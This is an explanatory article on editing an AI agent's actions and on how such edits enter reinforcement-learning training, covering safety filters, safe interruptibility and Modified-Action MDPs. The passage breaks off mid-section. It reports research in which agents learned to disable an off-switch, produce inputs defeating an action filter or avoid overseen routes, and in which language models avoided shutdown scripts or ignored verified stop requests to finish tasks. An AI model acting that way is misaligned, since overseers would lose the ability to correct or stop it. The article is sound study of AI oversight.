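# Editing an AI agent's action instead of vetoing it: training credit, task intent and responsibility

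## What a partial override is

In a partial override, an overseer changes part of an action that an AI agent has proposed, and the action goes ahead with the rest of the agent's choice intact. The agent may be a robot arm about to move or a program about to send a payment. It may also be a person driving a car with an automatic co-pilot. The overseer can be a person or software, such as a safety filter that alters actions only when they would break a safety rule.

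A partial override, or edit for short, lies between approval and takeover. Approval lets the agent's action through unchanged. In a takeover, the overseer discards the agent's action and substitutes their own, for one step or many. An overseer can also veto the action, which blocks it without running anything in its place.

A little notation makes the boundaries exact. Write *a* for the proposed action, *a'* for the executed action and *s* for the situation. The overseer then amounts to a function that takes the situation and the proposal and returns what runs:

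a' = E(s, a)

Under approval, E(s, a) = a. Under a veto, E returns no action. Under a takeover, E(s, a) = e, where *e* is the overseer's own choice and would be the same whatever the agent had proposed. An edit returns an action that differs from *a* but still depends on it.

Control engineers already write safety filters this way. In *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025), a filter is a function from the current state and the intended input to the input the machine receives, and the definition is the same whether the intended input comes from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, use a looser version, which gives each possible executed action a probability. That suits human overseers, who may not edit the same proposal the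 same way twice. (It also covers a robot with a damaged motor, where executed and intended actions differ and there is no overseer at all.)

Vetoes are harder to distinguish from takeovers for robots than for software. A payment program can withhold a payment, but a moving robot has to do something. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that "taking no action" usually counts as one of the available actions, most often the one with every command set to zero. Vetoing a robot's movement therefore generally means ordering it to stop, which is strictly speaking a takeover with e = 0 and may be dangerous on a motorway.

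### Blending and projection

Two standard formulas apply when the action is a number or a list of numbers. Suppose a robot proposes a speed of 1.0, the limit is 0.6, and the overseer would have chosen 0.2.

Blending executes a weighted average of the two choices:

a' = (1 − α)a + αe

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and is the overseer's share. With α = 0.3, the robot moves at 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. Setting α = 0 is approval, and setting α = 1 is takeover. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) uses this convention, but in many robotics papers α is the robot's share, which is 1 − α here.

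Projection replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one:

a' = the permitted action â that minimises dist(a, â)

Here dist measures the distance between actions, often as straight-line distance. The permitted speeds are those up to 0.6, so the closest to 1.0 is 0.6. A proposal that is already permitted is left unchanged. Projection is the usual way to make a minimal edit, which is the smallest change, by the chosen measure, that makes an action acceptable.

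Projection applies the limit without considering the overseer's preference for 0.2. Blending uses that preference but not the limit, so its result, 0.76, is still illegal. The blend would comply only if the overseer's weight were at least 0.5. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the average of a safe human input and a safe machine input can be unsafe. For example, if the robot steers left of a pillar and the overseer steers right of it, the average heads for the pillar. This cannot happen with a speed limit, because any speed between two legal speeds is also legal.

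The weight can vary. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested one robot arm under three rules: full takeover whenever the operator touched the controls, an even split, and a weight that depends on how closely the operator's and robot's commands agree. Under the third rule, the operator's share is below 1% when the two commands point the same way, half when they are at right angles, and above 99% when they are opposed. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, compute separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, so a person can correct the arm's height while the robot keeps most of the control of its wrist. Their weights also shift toward the person when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation or the person pushes hard.

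Projection onto a speed limit of 0.6 changes proposals of 1.0 and 3.0 to 0.6, so all that remains of the agent's choice is that it was over the limit. More of the choice remains when the action has several parts. If the robot proposes a speed and a heading, a cap on speed leaves the heading unchanged.

In TanStack's *Tool Approval*, a guide to building chat agents that ask permission, an agent proposes a transfer of 20 to Ada. The reviewer changes the amount to 12, keeps the recipient, and attaches the note "Capped to policy". If 12 is the ceiling, this is projection applied to one field. If the reviewer had instead chosen 12 because the invoice was for 12, the payment would be the same, but the edit would be a takeover of the amount combined with approval of the recipient. Neither averaging nor projection helps with the recipient, because there is no average of Ada and Bob, and it is hard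 to say which permitted person is closest to Ada. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a usable distance may not exist when actions are drawn from a list of separate options.

| Response | What runs | Speed (proposed: 1.0) | Payment (proposed: 20 to Ada) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | The proposal | 1.0 | 20 to Ada |
| Veto | Nothing | No movement | No transfer |
| Takeover | The overseer's choice | 0.2 | Whatever transfer the reviewer writes |
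| Edit by projection | The closest permitted action | 0.6 | 12 to Ada, if 12 is the ceiling |
| Edit by blending, α = 0.3 | The weighted average | 0.76 | Possible for the amount, meaningless for the recipient |

### Where edits occur

In shared control, a person and a machine operate the same device, and the machine often edits the person's input. In *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) built such an overseer for a simulated race car and a simulated balancing robot. Many times a second, the program samples a grid of the inputs the driver could give and predicts where each would lead over the next stretch of time. It then projects the driver's input onto the safe ones by brute-force search, discarding every input that ends in an unsafe state and executing the remaining one closest to the driver's own.

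Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to a copilot for a moon-landing video game and a real quadrotor, but defined the permitted set differently. Their copilot discards actions that it predicts will turn out badly, then picks the remaining action closest to the pilot's input. It can therefore exclude an action for being clumsy, even if the action breaks no rule.

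Safety filters do similar work on machines that learn. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed 47 works that guarantee safety both during training and in use, and sorted the methods into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that may be unrelated, such as a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller, so it is a takeover by software. Projection edits the proposed action. Masking removes unsafe actions from the agent's options beforehand, so there is no unsafe proposal to replace or edit.

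Software agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with particular arguments, such as "transfer" with an amount and a recipient. Several frameworks can pause a call and put it to a person. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for one widely known framework, offers four decisions: approve the call, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or respond, which is for tools whose whole purpose is to ask the person something. Its example of an edit is changing the recipient of an email before it goes out. In the mode it recommends for new agents, an edit can change the arguments but has to keep the same tool, which is a tidy place to draw the line between an edit and a takeover. (LangChain also advises reviewers to keep their edits small.)

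Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers building on Claude, calls the same option "approve with changes" and gives an example in which a program redirects a command from a temporary folder to a sealed-off one. Claude then receives the result but no notice of the change, whereas LangChain by default adds a note that a reviewer replaced the call. Pydantic lets an approver override a call's arguments or deny the call with a message. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a browser page where people can revise an agent's draft emails, plans and code before they take effect. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) study an automatic reviewer that lets a tool call through or replaces it.

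### How edits enter training

Some of these agents keep learning from the results of their actions, so an edit changes their training data as well as their behaviour. The usual framework for this is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error.

The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action in each situation. After each step it receives a *reward*, a number for how well that step went. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The total that the agent is trying to maximise is

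r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29 today. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total to expect, on average, after taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy from then on. For the robot, going at 1.0 might earn an early arrival and risk a collision, and its action value nets the one against the other.

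A *training signal* is whatever the training method uses to adjust the policy. In reinforcement learning, it comes from rewards. In imitation learning, it is an example of what to do, which the policy is trained to imitate. *Credit* is how much of a good or bad outcome the method assigns to a given action.

Suppose the policy proposed 1.0, an edit reduced it to 0.6, and the robot moved at 0.6 and received the resulting reward. A typical training record holds the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, so it has only one slot for the two actions. Krasowski and colleagues list four practices: record the proposal; record the proposal and subtract a penalty from the reward; record the executed action; or keep both a penalised record of the proposal and an accurate record of the executed action. None is obviously correct. Recording 1.0 credits the proposal with the results of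 a different action. Recording 0.6 is accurate, but it trains the policy on an action it did not choose, and some learning algorithms assume that their data came from the current policy.

### Two authors

People who design, study and judge these systems disagree about how an edited action should count in the agent's training, whether a small edit keeps the task intact, and who is responsible for what the edited action does. A veto raises the same questions in a milder form, and a takeover produces an action with a single author. An edited action has two authors and may be one that neither would have picked, as when the robot chose 1.0, the overseer chose 0.2, and the robot executed 0.76.

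Mixing a user's action with the robot's can make that user's influence harder to remove. Pathak and Krishna simulated robots that three scripted users corrected in turn, with retraining after each session, and then tried to remove one user's influence. Their target was the robot that would have existed if that user had never taken part, which they could compute in simulation. When users corrected the robot by taking over, repeating the other users' training sessions in their original order came as close to the target as random variation in training allows. When users only nudged the robot, with α = 0.3, the same procedure missed the target by about 1.5 times the distance that random variation explains in a delivery task and 1.7 times in a robot-arm task. With nudges, none of the other methods they tried reached the target either. One reason is that each recorded nudge was 70% the robot's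 own action, which the removed user had already helped to shape. The users were programs with fixed preferences and the networks were small, so the exact ratios may not carry over to real robots.

A veto is much simpler to handle than a partial override. The designer still has to decide whether to penalise the blocked proposal, but does not have to divide credit for the results between the agent and whoever edited its action.

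An edit can also make an unfinished task harder to notice than a veto would. Suppose the agent was sending Ada 20 to settle a bill. After a veto, the bill is plainly unpaid, and the agent knows the transfer was refused and can try something else. If the transfer is instead edited to 12, it goes through without an error, and the missing 8 is easy to overlook.

Suppose an agent proposes a transfer to Ada, who is the wrong person to pay, and the reviewer sees her name but corrects only the amount before sending the money. The agent chose Ada, but in TanStack's system the reviewer resubmits her name too, because an edit replaces the full set of arguments. The transfer function receives the same kind of input whether the model or the reviewer wrote it, so unless the application logs the edit, the payment doesn't show who decided what. If the reviewer had vetoed the transfer, no money would have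 gone to the wrong person, and only the reviewer's refusal would be open to dispute.

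## The view that training should ignore the edit

Langlois and Everitt give the example of a self-driving car whose supervisor keeps it on the road during training but not once it is in use. If the training method treats the supervisor's edits to the steering as part of how the world works, the car learns to rely on them, because steering towards the verge looks harmless when someone always turns the wheel back.

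An agent can also learn to avoid edits. Corrections tend to reduce its reward, so training that takes them into account encourages the agent to act where the overseer cannot see it, or to disable the overseer's controls. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated an automatic action filter.

A training method that ignored edits would prevent both problems. The overseer could edit as often as they liked, and each edit would still change what happened at the time. But the agent would learn the policy that is best when nobody edits, which is also the policy the designers wanted if they wrote the reward function correctly.

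### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, so it should learn to go outside. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, and the robot gets no reward. Going out for a box therefore yields 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors.

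Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Armstrong had earlier proposed paying the agent compensation for an interruption. The 2016 paper instead makes an interruption look like the agent's own choice: for a while, a different policy picks the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results as usual. The probability that action *a* runs in situation *s* is then

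θI(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's policy, π_INT is the policy that takes over, I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect when called for. The formula averages the two policies' probabilities but doesn't blend their actions. At each step one policy or the other picks the whole action, so every interruption is a takeover.

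An agent that learns from interrupted experience is *safely interruptible* if its own policy π still comes to choose the actions that would be best if the agent were never interrupted again.

Maximising reward with interruptions included fails this test. The proof uses two situations and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first, the agent can receive a reward of 0.9 and stay, or receive 1 and move to the second. There it can keep receiving 1, but the overseer may force it to take an action that gives no reward. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so the reward-maximising policy is to stay in the first situation, where nobody interrupts.

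Whether a learning algorithm passes depends on a detail of its arithmetic. Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms, keeps a table with an estimated action value for every action in every situation. After each step it moves the estimate for the executed action part of the way towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest value in the table for the next situation)

Sarsa, a close relative, uses a different target:

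target = reward + γ × (value of the action executed next)

An interruption changes which action runs next, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also made Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change to the target, which then uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action runs.

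Some researchers had worried that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, because shutdown lowers its expected reward. As a counterexample, the paper describes an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Even this agent can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, in which its shortfall from the best policy, averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

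### The Modified-Action Markov Decision Process

Langlois and Everitt extended the idea from takeovers to edits of any kind. Their starting point is the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process or MDP. It has five parts: the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability of each next situation after each action, the rewards, and the discount γ. They add a sixth part:

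P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action *a* runs in situation *s* when the agent's policy is π

The result is a Modified-Action MDP (MAMDP), which has two policies. The *virtual policy* π is what the agent would do if left alone, and the *empirical policy* is what actually runs.

For example, suppose the speed limit is 0.6 and a robot's virtual policy picks a speed of 1.0 with probability 50%, 0.6 with probability 30% and 0.2 with probability 20%. Projection turns every 1.0 into 0.6, so the empirical policy picks 0.6 with probability 80% and 0.2 with probability 20%. Masking removes 1.0 and scales up the probabilities of the other two speeds, to 60% for 0.6 and 40% for 0.2.

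P_A depends on the agent's whole policy, not only on the action it picked. The model therefore also covers an overseer who simulates the agent or inspects its neural network's internal activity before deciding what to allow.

In an ordinary MDP, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. In a MAMDP they come apart. Q-learning looks for action values that satisfy

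Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average over next situations s₂ of the highest Q(s₂, b) for any action b)

where R(s, a) is the reward. P_A appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution cannot depend on the overseer. It is the optimal policy for the same world without edits. The proof takes two lines, and Langlois and Everitt count it among their most significant results. Edits affect how often each executed action turns up in the training data, but whatever the data show about that action is still true.

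The paper distinguishes two versions of Sarsa. *Virtual Sarsa* computes its target with an action drawn from the virtual policy, which is the 2016 repair, and has the same solution as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that runs next, so its values are correct for an agent under that overseer. However, it chooses its current action as if that action were certain to run, so it accounts for later edits but not for an edit to the current action. It therefore has an incentive to seek situations with less oversight, but not to disguise its present choice.

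Direct reward maximisation, the fourth approach, tries out whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward. Evolution strategies work this way, and they adapt to oversight in whatever way increases reward.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that is best without edits if every action runs infinitely often in every situation. Empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. In one counterexample, the overseer replaces action 3 with a bad action only when the policy picks action 3 with probability 1. While the probability is below 1, action 3 looks best and training raises its probability. Once the probability reaches 1, the edits begin and action 3 no longer looks best.

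### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes a step that earns 0 and brings it to a junction, and the discount is 0.9. Its own choice at the junction is worth 10, but the overseer will edit that choice into an action worth 4. The targets for the first step are:

- Q-learning: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Virtual Sarsa: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- Empirical Sarsa: 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

If another route, worth 5, bypasses the junction, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa still choose the junction, since 9 is more than 5. Empirical Sarsa takes the other route and never reaches the overseer.

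Because Q-learning ignores edits, its agent collects 3.6 while the overseer is present, when it could have collected 5. After the overseer leaves, it collects 9, while an agent trained by Empirical Sarsa still takes the route worth 5. If the overseer is present on a fraction *p* of trips, the junction is worth 9 − 5.4*p* on average, which is more than 5 when *p* is below about 74%. An overseer who will always be present is therefore a reason to count edits in training.

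The example also assumes that the 10 is correct. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward function, so an unedited agent would do what the designers want. If the overseer edits the agent's action because the reward function overrates it, the 10 is too high, and an agent that learns to ignore the edits will take that action as soon as nobody stops it.

### Off-switches and whisky

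The best-known experiments use two small grid worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Reaching the goal earns 50 points in both.

In Off-Switch, the agent loses a point for each step, and the path to the goal runs through a narrow corridor. When the agent enters one cell, it has a 50% chance of being stuck there until the episode ends. It can prevent this by stepping on a button that disables the interruption, but this makes its walk longer. The designers want it to leave the button alone.

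In Whisky-Gold, the agent earns 5 points for drinking a flask of whisky on the way to the goal, but 90% of its later moves are then random, which makes the goal hard to reach. Here the designers want the agent to foresee the damage and walk round the flask.

Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on slightly altered versions of both worlds, with 15 runs each. They shrank the whisky grid and, because random moves do little harm on a small grid, biased the drunken moves away from the goal.

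| Training rule | Target in the worked example | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 9 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | 9 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | 3.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None; it scores whole policies | Yes | No |

Every algorithm succeeded in only one of the two worlds. (Virtual Sarsa was less steady than the table suggests. Individual runs fluctuated between strategies late in the Off-Switch training, probably because the learning rate never shrank.) Mathematically, an overseer's edit and the whisky's effect are both a gap between the action the policy picks and the action that runs, so a rule that ignores the edit also ignores the damage the whisky does. A robot trained this way would be no more likely to avoid a route that wrecks its motors than a route with a supervisor on it.

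The results also showed that whether an algorithm ignores edits depends on which next action goes into the target. Leike and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy, like Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning. But Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores edits.

A third environment suggests another advantage of ignoring edits, which is that an overseer can learn a lot from an agent that keeps proposing what it would do if left alone. The environment's reward function contained a loophole, and a supervisor aborted the real task whenever a simulation showed the agent exploiting it. In all 100 runs, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing the loophole and earned close to −3, the reward for an aborted task, although completing the task without the loophole earned 2. Langlois and Everitt still call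 them arguably the preferable agents, because they made the flaw in the reward function obvious.

### Recording the executed or the proposed action

Q-learning ignores edits only if the training record contains the executed action. Suppose the record in the worked example contains the proposed action instead. The agent proposes its favourite action at the junction, the overseer edits it, and the record pairs the proposal with the edited action's result, which is worth 4. After enough repetitions, the proposal's value in the table falls from 10 to 4. If no other action at the junction is worth more than 4, the target for the first step falls from 9 to 3.6, and the Q-learning agent takes the rival route as well.

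Leike and colleagues encountered this when they trained neural networks on Off-Switch using Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, and A2C, an on-policy method. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not. But Rainbow's indifference depended on a small change to the code, which made it learn from "up" when the interruption replaced its proposed move, "left", with "up". Had it learned from "left", the data would have shown that moving left in the corridor often leaves the agent where it is, which is a reason to press the button.

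This sensitivity lets a designer decide case by case what the agent should take into account. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask in Whisky-Gold if the record held each action as it was before the whisky altered it. A robot could likewise learn from the executed speed when a supervisor slows it down, and from the commanded speed when a worn motor does. The designer has to know which of the two happened, so the system should log the command both before and after the supervisor's edit. The method also requires that the change depend only on the action chosen, so it cannot handle an overseer who reacts to the policy as a whole.

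Software agents often lack such a log. In the tool-approval system described in the previous section, the agent receives the result of an edited call without being told about the edit. A training set built from that agent's transcripts would contain the proposed calls, and training on it would count the edits even if nobody intended it.

Recording the executed action is not always enough to make the agent ignore edits. Many modern algorithms speed up learning with multi-step targets, which add up the actual rewards from several steps before using estimated values. In the worked example, a target that includes the reward from the junction also includes the result of the edited action. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off in Rainbow for that reason. With three-step targets, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so it was no longer ignoring the edits.

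### What the proofs assume

The convergence proofs cover tables, which store a separate value for every action in every situation. A neural network does not store these values separately, so training on one action can shift its estimates for others. Rainbow's result in Off-Switch suggests that the indifference can also hold in a network, but the evidence is weak. The network had two layers of 100 units, the researchers discarded the worst quarter of their 20 runs, and pressing the button made a difference of only about 4 points.

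A more serious difficulty is the requirement that every action run infinitely often in every situation. An overseer who always edits a certain action prevents it from ever running. In the worked example, Q-learning can use the value 10 only if the agent's own choice has sometimes gone through unedited. Otherwise the table still holds its initial number.

The 2016 proof avoids this problem by letting some interruptions fail. One schedule that meets its conditions sets θ to 1 − 1/log(t) at step *t*. About 7% of attempted interruptions would still fail after a million steps, and about 5% after a billion. Another schedule depends on how often the agent has been in a situation, and its failure rate falls from 10% after 100 visits to 1% after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017),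 which extends the idea to several agents learning together, likewise calls Q-learning safely interruptible only if exploration meets certain conditions.

A supervisor can enforce a rule without exception and still satisfy the requirement, if the rule depends on how the agent reached a situation. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives two examples on a four-by-four grid. If the supervisor forbids two right turns in a row, the agent can still try a right turn in any cell, provided it arrives by a suitable path. But the agent can never turn right in the bottom two rows if the supervisor allows a right turn only after two moves up, and it may then miss the best policy. Chen derives an exact condition that distinguishes the two kinds of rule, but applying it requires a deterministic environment that the designer fully understands.

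Ordinary safety filters fall on the wrong side of this line. A filter that turns every speed above 0.6 into 0.6 never lets the robot experience 1.0. Nor does a supervisor who always catches the car let it find out what happens at the verge. Q-learning has then learned nothing about the dangerous action, for or against, and if the supervisor leaves, the car may drive off the road out of ignorance. The case for ignoring edits began with an overseer who will not always be there, and its guarantee is missing for the overseer who never lets a mistake through. (Designers often add a penalty for proposing a forbidden action, which gives up on ignoring edits.)

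Ignoring an interruption is sometimes the wrong aim. If an operator stops a machine every night at two, the machine should finish or secure its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

One criticism concerns the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to work out which incentives each algorithm creates. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, redraws the main diagram because it could suggest that the agent sees each modification before it acts. In the corrected version, the agent sees only the situation, and its policy adapts to the overseer through training. The paper also shows that one diagram can support opposite conclusions about incentives, depending on how a reader interprets it. This weakens the general claims about incentives, but not the propositions about Q-learning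 and Sarsa, which rest on equations.

### Large models

There seems to be no published test of whether a large language model trained under edits learns to ignore them, and the theory gives little reason to assume it would. Developers mostly train these models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to high reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible. A2C, which pressed the button, is a policy-gradient method.

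Langlois and Everitt ran one small experiment that included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the best option, as if their choices would be carried out unchanged, and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy adapted and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two better options and had the worst average, −0.54. The paper does not explain REINFORCE's behaviour, although it matters most for language models.

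Recent work on language models concerns shutdown rather than edits. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of 13 models avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, telling three models how to shut themselves down removed the behaviour entirely. If a clearer instruction is enough to stop the behaviour, confusion explains it at least as well as an incentive acquired in training.

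Confusion does not explain every failure to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of unfinished tasks and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. In those conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, and some models wrote that they wanted to finish the task. The failure rates are low, and the study does not trace the failures to any feature of training.

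*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of this idea in training. It describes models trained with a reward for being neutral about how long they run. When the models could then give something up to influence when they were shut down, the average probability of doing so was 0.30 for a Qwen model, compared with 0.62 without the training, and 0.23 for a Llama model, compared with 0.42. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, but these models scored close to the maximum on the study's measure of usefulness. It is untested whether a similar reward could make a model neutral about edits, which change what it does rather than how long it runs.

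An agent that ignores edits in training still has to notice them while it works. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents built on six strong language models by adding to, revising or withdrawing the user's request partway through a task. Even capable agents often carried on with outdated assumptions. The theory does not call for this, because after an edit a Q-learning agent observes its actual situation and chooses its next action from there.

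## The view that the editor is part of the agent's environment

Some overseers stay in place after training. If a robot's motor controller will always cap its speed at 0.6, how well the robot would do at 1.0 hardly matters. The robot chooses only what speed to propose, and the cap's effect on that proposal is one of its consequences, like the effect of friction or a sloping floor. Training should therefore record the proposed speed and credit it with whatever followed.

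In the previous section's junction example, an edit turns a choice worth 10 into an action worth 4. Under a permanent overseer, an agent that ignores edits never earns more than 3.6 a trip, while one that takes them into account chooses the rival route and earns 5.

Counting the edit also removes the need for forbidden actions to run now and then during training. A robot that treats the filter as part of the world never has to experience 1.0. It needs to know what happens when it *proposes* 1.0, and it can find that out as often as it likes. With E(s, a) again standing for the action that runs,

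value of proposing *a* = Q(s, E(s, a))

so proposing 1.0 is worth exactly what moving at 0.6 is worth.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead recommends training value estimates on the executed action, because otherwise they assign outcomes to actions that never ran. This objection is fair if the estimates are meant to measure the value of executing an action, but if they measure the value of proposing one, they are accurate as long as the filter stays in place.

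The overseer has to be consistent. If the same proposal in the same situation always leads to the same edit, or to the same odds of each edit, the environment with the overseer included is an ordinary Markov decision process, and standard algorithms work on it unchanged. An overseer who grows stricter over time doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one who reacts to the agent's whole policy, which the Modified-Action MDP was built to include.

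### What a permanent filter costs

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not limit how good an agent can become, contrary to what engineers have often assumed. The paper counts an action as safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever after taking it. A perfect filter leaves every safe proposal alone and replaces every unsafe one with a safe action. Under such a filter, the best policy for the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

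This holds because the filter does not alter any policy that never fails, so it takes nothing useful away, and it replaces anything else the agent proposes with something safe. The proof also assumes that training starts from safe situations, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the world nor the filter changes over time.

This guarantee does not hold for a filter that is too cautious. If the filter caps the speed at 0.5 when 0.6 would be safe, the agent learns the best policy for a cap of 0.5. Perfect filters are also hard to build. Oh and colleagues' exact method becomes impractical when it takes more than six numbers to describe the situation, so they approximated it with neural networks and tested the result on a simulated car. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as it could inside a wall.

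One version of the filter simulated each proposal and checked that the car could still stop safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. Another relied on a network's estimate of safety and allowed some, though fewer than two methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, the car ended up earning at least as much as it did under those methods. (Both filters replaced an unsafe action with a fallback, so these were takeovers. The proof covers projection too.)

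*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Training credited each proposal with the result of the filtered action, and the reward had no safety term. In a simulated walking task, the robot had a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of an unfiltered robot's return. When a strong push made it impossible to stay upright safely, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person nearby. The filter was a learned approximation, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to this robot.

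An agent can also make good use of a filter it can rely on. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose how long to wait before their next update. With a filter and a penalty for triggering it, the pendulum controller averaged 0.385 seconds between updates, compared with only 0.266 seconds without them. The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

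### Inside the environment or inside the policy

Treating the filter as part of the world is one of two common ways to train with it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare it with building the filter into the policy. Both designs run the same sequence:

situation → proposal → executed action → result

In the environment design, the policy outputs a proposed action, and the filter is part of the environment that responds to it. The policy design instead makes the filter the policy's last layer, so the policy outputs the executed action. Training then has to account for how a change to the network would change the action after projection.

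In principle the choice between the two designs doesn't matter, because Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value in every situation is the same in both. Each policy in one design has a counterpart in the other that executes the same actions, since the agent can get any permitted action by proposing it. The proof assumes that every situation has at least one permitted action, and that the permitted set has no dents or holes, so each proposal has a single closest permitted action.

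The differences arise in learning, because of how the agent improves. Most methods for continuous actions train two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. After each batch of experience, the method computes a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the actor would most increase the critic's estimate, and moves the actor slightly in that direction. If the estimate doesn't change when the action changes, the gradient is zero and the actor doesn't change.

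For some algorithms, the two designs are also identical in practice. A2C, whose policy picks actions at random from a distribution, uses a critic that scores situations instead of actions, so both designs produce the same update at every step. TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in the same situation, uses a critic that scores actions, so it matters whether the critic receives the proposed action or the executed one.

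### Action aliasing

With a limit of 0.6, the editor changes proposals of 0.7 and 1.0 to 0.6. In both cases the robot moves at the same speed, reaches the same place and earns the same reward, so it can't learn from its experience that 0.7 was closer to being allowed. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

If 0.6 is the best speed, aliasing does no harm while the filter remains, since either proposal produces that speed. It becomes a problem when the best speed is lower, say 0.4, because a robot that proposes 1.0 would have to lower its proposal below 0.6 before its reward changed. In the environment design, an accurate critic gives the same score to every proposal above 0.6, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't move the actor toward lower speeds.

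The policy design runs into the same problem elsewhere. Its critic scores only executed actions, so it can register that 0.6 is too fast. But the gradient has to pass back through the projection, and the chain rule of calculus gives

effect of changing the proposal = (effect of changing the executed speed) × (change in executed speed per unit change in proposal)

Below the limit the last factor is 1. Above it the factor is 0, because the executed speed stays at 0.6 whatever the robot proposes. The whole product is then 0, however much higher the critic's estimate is for slower speeds, and this is called the *vanishing gradient*.

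If the action also includes a heading, a cap on speed doesn't change the heading, so the heading's gradient remains. If the proposal exceeds limits on both speed and heading, both gradients can disappear.

The vanishing gradient is the more stubborn of the two problems, because it follows exactly from the projection. The flat region in the environment design appears only if the critic is accurate. A neural network trained on limited data usually gets the region slightly wrong, and the resulting slope may be enough to move the actor. (It may also move it the wrong way.)

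### Penalising the edit

The usual repair in the environment design is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the square of the edit:

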